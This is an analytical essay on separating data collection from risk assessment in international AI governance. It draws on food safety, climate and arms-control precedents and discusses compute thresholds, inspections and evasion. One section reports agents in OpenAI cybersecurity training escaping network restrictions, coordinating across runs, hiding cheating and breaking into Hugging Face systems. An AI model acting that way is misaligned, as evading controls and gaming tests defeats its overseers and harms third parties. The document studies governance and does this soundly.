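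The experts' findings do not depend on how governments vote. In the 2000s they judged that people could safely eat small residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. The European Union, China and Russia opposed a standard allowing them, and Codex adopted one in 2012 by 69 votes to 67. The EU kept its own ban, partly because its food safety agency considered the evidence on human safety too weak. Separating the assessment from the vote did not produce agreement, but governments could dispute the standard without changing the assessment.

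The experts still make choices about caution before any government votes. Their limit for the sweetener aspartame is an example:

1. In rats, the highest daily dose that caused no harm was 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.
2. The experts divided this by 10, in case people are more sensitive than rats.
3. They divided it by 10 again, because some people are more sensitive than others.
4. The result was 40 milligrams per kilogram, or 2,800 milligrams a day for an adult weighing 70 kilograms.

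The factors of 10 are conventions, and a committee that used factors of 20 would have set a stricter limit from the same rat data. The committee has no laboratory and relies heavily on studies that manufacturers submit. An AI panel that assessed companies' own test results would depend on those companies in the same way.

Two assessors can also confuse the public even when neither is wrong. In July 2023 the WHO's cancer agency classed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic" on the same day that the expert committee left its intake limit unchanged. The cancer agency asked whether aspartame could cause cancer at any dose, while the committee asked how much was safe to consume. If one AI institution reported that a model could help an attacker and another reported that the risk was low, newspapers would probably present that as a contradiction too.

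### The American report that kept both jobs in one agency

In the early 1980s, American industry groups suspected regulators of shaping the science to suit decisions they had already made, and wanted a central scientific panel to take over risk assessment from agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The National Research Council, part of the US national academies, examined the idea in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The report became famous for distinguishing risk assessment, which estimates harm, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. But its committee advised against giving the two jobs to different institutions, partly because that would make it harder for assessors and decision-makers to communicate.

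Instead, the committee wanted each agency to write down its assessment before deciding and to publish guidelines for choices that science could not settle, like the factors of 10. It divided an assessment into four steps, which can also be applied to AI:

| Step | For a chemical | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Does it cause cancer in animals? | Can the model break into computers? |
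| Relate dose to response | How does the risk rise with the dose? | How does success rise with more attempts or better tools? |
| Estimate exposure | How much do people breathe or eat? | Who can use the model, and with what safeguards? |
| Combine the results | How many extra cancers are likely? | How much damage is likely? |

Testers could supply most of the information needed for the first two steps. But exposure depends on users, attackers and defenders, so a body that collected only chip logs and test scores would give its assessors almost no information about it.

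Later committees recommended closer links between assessors and decision-makers. *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) asked the EPA to explain its default assumptions and say when it would depart from them. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that officials and affected people should help to frame the questions before experts begin. *Science and Decisions* (2009) proposed starting from the options open to the decision-maker, so that assessors would not spend years on details that made no difference to the decision. It criticized the EPA for having been assessing the solvent trichloroethylene since the 1980s. None of these committees wanted managers to dictate the results, but they had found that assessors who did not know what the decision was could produce sound answers that were late and irrelevant to it.

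### The assessors AI already has

Two international groups already assess AI. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is a UN body of 40 experts. The General Assembly adopted its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* without a vote in August 2025. The appointment of its members the following February was more contentious, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian expert's links to state institutions. Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along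 with Russia and China.

Two American and two Chinese experts sit on the panel, all in a personal capacity. It produces an annual report and shorter thematic briefs, which can be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it, and it must exclude military uses. No government signs off on its findings. Its reports inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments that lasts at most two days a year and is a much weaker forum than the climate treaty talks. Britain asked the panel's members to publish rules on how they use evidence and handle disagreement.

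The other group writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it and also co-chairs the UN panel. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The list of those that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States. The writers had full control of the content and made no policy recommendations. They limited the report to risks at the frontier of AI so that it would complement the UN panel's broader work.

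| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say | Governments, on the summary | The members | The chair and writers |
| Usual interval | Five to seven years | One year, plus briefs | About one year |
| Evidence | Published research | Published research and company disclosures | Mainly published research |
| Monitoring system behind it | The WMO's and others | None | None |

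Climate scientists had decades of shared measurements before governments asked for a summary, but governments created bodies to assess AI before comparable measurements existed. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described the institutions needed for independent assessment of capabilities and risks as "embryonic". It also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

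### The UN panel's first brief

The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions. They communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, tried to hide their cheating, and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

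*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is careful about its mandate. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, but makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

The publicity went further than the brief. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". In it, panel member Qinghua Lu called for adapting existing safeguards and developing new ones. The UN's news service then reported that the panel had called for stronger safeguards, so readers got a recommendation even though the panel had kept its recommendations out of the brief. The IPCC's approval procedure would probably have caught the sentence about unravelling,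 but it would also have delayed the brief for months or years.

Critics objected to the panel's choice of subject as well as its conclusions. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the panel chose this incident and treated it mainly as a problem with AI agents. They would have emphasised the company's careless security and legal liability, and they criticise passages that attribute human motives to the agents. This is partly unfair, because the press release described neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the brief attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices". But the panel gave more weight to control of the technology than to liability, and that choice favours some policies over others.

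A monitoring body would have made the panel's choice of incident easier to defend. The panel had to rely on METR's investigation, earlier research, and what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed, so it wrote about an incident that was already widely known. With standardised records of, say, 60 comparable incidents, it could have reported how many involved agents evading controls and how many came from ordinary security failures. The panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

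### Two reports or one observatory

Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024 that two institutions should assess AI, arguing that a single one could not be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government at once. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved in the drafting, as at the IPCC. Independent scientists elsewhere would publish an annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Possible hosts for the annual report were the network of national AI institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy members, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. None was ideal; for example, the network had the closest contact with companies but few member countries, while the council was globally inclusive but had uncertain funding.

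The UN instead created a panel of independent scientists that must report annually and doesn't need governments to approve its reports, which is close to what Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They feared that such a panel would dilute its content on AI risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The September brief was hardly diluted, so the worry about dilution looks exaggerated so far. The American vote suggests that the worry about legitimacy was justified, though line-by-line approval probably wouldn't have won over a government that objected to the UN dealing with AI at all.

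This proposal separates two kinds of assessment and gives less detail about collecting data. Pouget and colleagues suggest "trusted intermediaries" that would receive confidential data from companies, then filter, combine and anonymise them for scientists. These would in effect be data collectors, but an assessor who received only filtered data could not tell what the intermediaries had removed.

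In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) propose a single body that would do both jobs. It would run a worldwide incident database and a register of important AI systems, collect figures on spending and use, and set up working groups on subjects such as jobs and health. It would also publish an annual report and offer governments model laws. Its analysts could check the original incident reports when a summary was unclear, which an outside panel might not be able to do. But a company might hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to an organisation that could use it to argue for a new law. Mulgan and colleagues say that governments would keep the power to prescribe, but model laws come close to prescription.

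### What separation would cost

The biggest drawback of separating the two is that the assessor has less access to evidence. Companies hold most of the information about their newest models, and a panel that only reviews published research will miss much of it. The literature review *International AI Institutions* reports the objection that climate scientists had rich data and well-understood mechanisms, while researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need. A treaty could reduce the problem by giving a few of the assessor's members the right to read confidential records on the collector's premises. Governments would then have to trust those members with secrets, and a state that disliked the panel's conclusions might object to the collector holding the records at all. Giving the assessor more access therefore weakens the protection that separation gives the collector.

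Separation also takes time, because the collector has to process and release data before the assessor can start. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The table shows how far that measure would move while governments waited for an assessment:

| Time between evidence and report | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
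|---|---|---|
| 2 months, about the delay for the September brief | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months, an annual report | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 60 months, a short IPCC cycle | About 380 times | About 33,000 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last five years, so the bottom row only illustrates why the IPCC's schedule would not suit AI. Even an annual report goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, could already complete tasks more than twice that long 80% of the time. A collector could publish such figures as soon as it had them, without waiting for the assessment.

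Two institutions also compete for the same few experts. Besides Bengio, two senior advisers to the safety report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. The panel also cites the safety report for one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma," which is that by the time policymakers have good evidence, it may be too late to act. Agreement between the panel and the report is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent bodies would be. A separate institution for collecting data would need specialists too, and governments with few of them would have to choose which institution to help.

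Finally, collecting data already involves judgement, because the collector has to decide what to count. The observatory's register would select AI systems by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how high the stakes are. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in training and testing, not on sale, so a register that relied on the first two measures would have left them out. The incident database might have recorded them, but only after the break-in.

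Climate scientists have a partial remedy for this. The Global Climate Observing System, which the WMO and other international bodies founded in 1992, publishes a list of more than 50 variables that countries should measure, and scientists revise it as they learn what their assessments lack. An AI assessor could likewise propose additions to the collector's list, and member states would vote on them. After the Hugging Face break-in, it might have asked how many agents with internet access were running inside companies. The collector would have to publish any request that members rejected, so that readers of its data knew what was missing.

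## Can a body say more than raw data without giving a verdict?

An institution that only collects data still has to decide how to present it. It could send governments raw readings, or add an estimate, a score or several competing explanations without saying that a system is dangerous or that anyone is at fault. All these designs leave some judgements to other people, but they differ in who makes those judgements and whether they do so before or after a dispute begins.

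### Criteria agreed before the case

The test-ban organisation's screening formula removes an event only if the measurements count strongly against an explosion. The organisation gives separate labels to events that are too small to consider or that lack data, so that readers don't mistake a lack of evidence for a sign that no explosion took place.

An AI secretariat could treat power readings in the same way. The invented 150-megawatt site's electricity use over ninety days was consistent with one run of 5 × 10²⁵ to 4.2 × 10²⁶ operations, depending on how the operator used the chips. A cautious formula would screen out a site only if even its highest estimate fell below the limit of 10²⁶, so this site would stay on the list. The formula would screen out a site with the same chips if it drew less than about 36 megawatts. The test-ban Protocol, as reproduced by the U.S. Department of State,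 also provides for extra criteria to account for regional differences. The AI equivalent would be a separate power figure for each chip generation.

A label doesn't show how close a case came to the line, so the Protocol also requires a number for each event. For the 150-megawatt site, the number could be the chance that the run passed 10²⁶ operations, but that chance depends on how likely each value in the range is. It is about 86 per cent if every value is equally likely, and about 67 per cent if every doubling within the range is equally likely. Members would have to choose between these assumptions before any site was in dispute. Both figures also assume that the site trained a model, though it may have only answered customers' requests.

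The secretariat could also assign a fixed word to each range of probability. At the IPCC, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" for 80 to 95. The IPCC would therefore call an 86 per cent chance "likely", while an American analyst would call it "very likely". In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, ordinary readers took the IPCC's words to mean chances closer to 50 per cent than its scientists intended. They understood the words better when the numbers appeared alongside, so an AI body should print both.

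Some things, such as the strength of a company's safeguards, can't be calculated with a formula. Staff could rate them on a written scale and publish how often two raters agreed on the same case. Ansari did this with a four-point scale for how ready governance tools are. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty tools, giving the same rating for five and differing by one point on the other two. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but they show readers that another rater might have given a 3 instead of a 2.

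### Several readings of the same evidence

In May 2010, monitoring stations near North Korea detected traces of radioactive gas, and some scientists concluded that the country had carried out a small, unannounced nuclear test. *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* checked that claim against seismic records. The study located a small event 4 to 10 kilometres from the site of the 2009 test and found that its waves looked more like those of known earthquakes than those of known explosions. On-site inspections might have explained why the gas and the seismic waves pointed to different causes, but the test-ban treaty that provides for them was not in force.

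When readings conflict like this, a secretariat could publish both, with the evidence for each. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining several risk models, as weather forecasters do when they give more weight to models that have predicted well. No risk model has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. Inspections could create a similar record for training runs, because they would show which laboratory had read the power data correctly.

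Under this design, each laboratory should submit its interpretation before seeing any others and say what evidence would change it. Otherwise a government could commission a weak alternative explanation to make a clear case look doubtful.

A secretariat could also issue an analysis in the name of the government that requested it, as the test-ban treaty allows. All members can see the results, so others would notice if a government ordered ten analyses and quoted only the most damaging one. But this works only if some government is willing to publicly ask a question about a powerful state.

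### Inspections that no government has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked with Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements, would remove the need for one state to accuse another. They observe that states have tended not to use their right to demand a special inspection when the suspected state is allied with a great power. No member of the chemical weapons treaty demanded one in its first 25 years.

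The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties with many members, 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms used inspectors from an international institution, compared with 4.9 per cent in treaties between two states. These percentages match counts of 18 out of 38 and 3 out of 61. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that send data continuously, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

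These results come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and they describe what treaties provided for, not whether the provisions worked. More than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties had no institutional inspectors, and one treaty could be counted several times if it had several mechanisms. So the study is good evidence that states have often handed inspection to an organisation when there were too many of them to inspect one another, but weaker evidence for the group's view that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Russia and Syria repeatedly dismissed the OPCW's findings as political.

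The group's proposed AI treaty organisation would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit when a state asked, on a routine schedule at the largest sites, or automatically when the data showed an anomaly. An automatic visit would not establish whether a capability is dangerous. The group acknowledges that inspectors would have to judge that, whereas a chemical inspector can look for a substance.

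When the trigger is reached depends heavily on which estimate it uses. At the 150-megawatt site, the highest estimate would pass 10²⁶ operations after 22 days, while the run was still under way. The lowest would take 180 days, twice as long as the run lasted.

Staff would be hard to recruit. The group puts annual pay at $80,000 to $130,000 for inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW, and $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. The gap favours designs that rely on formulas, because a small expert team can write a formula that less specialised staff apply. Inspection visits need many more people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes on-site inspection as feasible today but hard to scale up. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding form, which includes destructive tests on sample chips and constant checks for deception, is not yet feasible.

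A much lower limit would remove most of the uncertainty about when a site had crossed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need prior written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The 150-megawatt site would pass 10²⁴ within about five hours on the highest estimate and two days on the lowest, so it would be clear without a score that a ninety-day run had broken the ban. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Because that verdict is in the treaty text, negotiators would have to defend it instead of the secretariat. But the ban would cover many models that already exist,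 and few governments are likely to accept it soon.

### What the body would publish about one site

Suppose a treaty requires operators to give notice of any run above 10²⁶ operations. The 150-megawatt site's meter records 324 gigawatt-hours over ninety days, and its operator declares a run of 9 × 10²⁵, just under the limit. A secretariat that only forwarded raw data would publish something like this:

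> The site's meter recorded 324 gigawatt-hours between 1 March and 29 May. The operator declared one training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The secretariat has not analysed either figure.

The operator could boast that its run was on an international register, which sounds like approval. A rival government could work out the highest estimate, 4.2 × 10²⁶, and present it as the body's own data. Governments without analysts would not know that this figure was the top of a wide range.

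With scored screening, the notice would give the range and the score:

> If the site was training a model, its power use is consistent with a run of 5 × 10²⁵ to 4.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The agreed formula gives a 67 per cent chance that such a run passed 10²⁶. This does not show that the operator trained a model or broke a rule.

A hostile government could quote the 67 per cent without the condition about training. Earlier, while the formula was being negotiated, states with many data centres could also push for one that gave low scores to sites like theirs.

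Three laboratories might read the same records in parallel:

> Laboratory A attributes the power use to one training run above 10²⁶ operations, laboratory B to several smaller runs, and laboratory C to customers' requests. A log of the jobs on each chip would show which explanation is right.

Each government could quote the laboratory it preferred, and the operator's home state could pressure its own laboratory to offer a harmless explanation. The sentence about the log limits the damage, because an operator that refused to release the log would have to explain why.

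An automatic trigger would produce a shorter notice, and much earlier:

> The highest estimate for this site passed 10²⁶ operations on 22 March. Inspectors will visit by 1 April. The rule applies to every site, so a visit does not imply wrongdoing.

The company could stop on the twenty-first day and move the work elsewhere. Its government could delay the inspectors' visas until the run was over, and a rival's intelligence service could try to place someone on the team. An operator with many sites could set off several triggers at once to exhaust the inspectors.

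A body with full powers of assessment might write:

> The operator trained one model with about 2 × 10²⁶ operations and did not give the required notice. The model would probably help an unskilled attacker shut down a power grid. The secretariat considers the risk high.

Meter readings could not support this statement, so the secretariat would need the job log and tests of the model. A rival could use the statement to justify sanctions or even an attack, just as Israel's government could use the IAEA board's vote on Iran. The secretariat might also soften the last sentence to keep its access to the country, and outsiders could not easily detect the change.

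The trigger's advantage over the score and the parallel readings is that it brings in new evidence. If the job log showed that the site had only served customers, the dispute would end without anyone assessing risk. Scored screening is cheaper and would suit the many sites that inspectors have no time to visit.

### Old criteria, evasion and misread scores

Formulas become outdated as hardware and software improve. The example's screening line of 36 megawatts would fall to about 7 with the chips that Epoch AI expects at Google's Omaha site in 2028, because they do far more computation with the same electricity. A secretariat that kept the old figure would screen out sites that could exceed the limit several times over. The limit would also become outdated, since developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. None of the European, American and British compute thresholds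 that Ansari compared counts the computation used to run a finished model, even though that computation can also raise the model's abilities.

Parallel readings are easier to keep current, because each laboratory can update its method without a vote. A full assessor can adapt just as quickly, but its findings from different years might then not be comparable. Scher and colleagues would update their limits by evaluating models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, which would show how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each number in a risk model and the evidence for them. Most participants in their workshop wanted revisions after events such as the release of a much more capable model, not only on a schedule.

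Companies can also stay under a threshold deliberately. If the operator in the example spread its run over five sites of 30 megawatts each, the highest estimate for each would be about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula would screen out all five, although together they could have done four times the permitted amount. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and if models below the threshold are safe. Training spread across many small clusters undermines the first condition. The paper's possible responses include a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a smaller maximum size for them, and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic, though skilled operators might disguise that traffic.

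The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would treat chips that work together over a network as one cluster, and would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inspectors would still have to discover that the chips were connected, and random visits would help. If a run were split across five sites just below the threshold, and inspectors visited a quarter of such sites, the chance that they would reach at least one of the five would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 per cent. A state that wanted to hide a run would be harder to catch than a company. Ansari assessed twenty tools for governing how people run models and judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state.

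The third failure is that readers treat a score as a verdict, and a secretariat can do this with its own formula. After North Korea announced its 2009 test, the test-ban organisation indicated in its first press releases that the event might have a significant earthquake signature. Koch suspects it was cautious because the event fell close to the screening line. The organisation also prepares its users poorly for such cases. Villagrán and colleagues report that the bulletin containing the scores has only 31 subscriptions, and that the courses for national data centres do not cover screening.

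An AI body could reduce the risk by putting the condition and the number in the same sentence, so that an editor would have to cut the sentence to remove the condition. It could also publish all its scores together each month, because a list of 46 flagged runs is harder to turn into an accusation against one company than a notice about a single site. Raw data would not solve the problem, because "no record of a run" can be read as an acquittal. Automatic visits would look like accusations at first, but probably less so once they were common. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, and most attract no attention.

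### Who may revise the criteria

Criteria agreed in advance keep the secretariat out of disputes only if somebody else can change them in time. The test-ban treaty has a relatively quick procedure for technical changes, including changes to the list of measurements used in screening, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and states then have 90 days to object. If nobody objects, the change takes effect 180 days after the secretariat announces that it has been approved, so an uncontested change can take about a year. In that time, the compute needed to reach a given AI capability probably falls to a third or less.

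Europe has a faster route. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold without the full Parliament's approval, although Parliament or the member governments can block the change within three months, or six if they extend the period. This procedure does not guarantee a quick decision. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, which many considered outdated.

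| What changes | Who decides | Vote | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening formula in the test-ban manual | Executive Council | Two thirds of its 51 members, if the matter is one of substance | No fixed period |
| List of measurements used in test-ban screening | All member states | No objection; otherwise consensus or, failing that, two thirds of those voting | About a year, longer if a state objects |
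| Main text of the test-ban treaty | A special conference | A majority of all members with no vote against, then ratification by every state that voted in favour | Probably years |
| EU compute threshold | European Commission | None, unless Parliament or the governments object | Three to six months after adoption |
| Limits in Scher and colleagues' draft | Head of the technical body, then the Executive Council | Any Council member can veto | At once, but only for 30 days without Council approval |

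The emergency power in the last row suits the pace of AI, but the Council would at first consist of the United States and China. Either country could let a tighter limit lapse after 30 days by refusing to approve it. The Council would also have to approve any challenge inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory.

Members could divide control over the criteria. Staff could update technical inputs, such as the power each type of chip uses, every month and publish the reasons. Members would vote on the limit itself, because it determines how much risk they accept. In an emergency, the head of the secretariat could tighten the limit, and the change would stand unless two thirds of the Council voted against it. The World Trade Organization has a stronger version of this rule, under which rulings in trade disputes take effect unless all members present agree to reject them.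 But the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges until none was left in 2020, which gave it another way to stop rulings it disliked. An AI body with strong voting rules would need similar rules for its appointments and budget.
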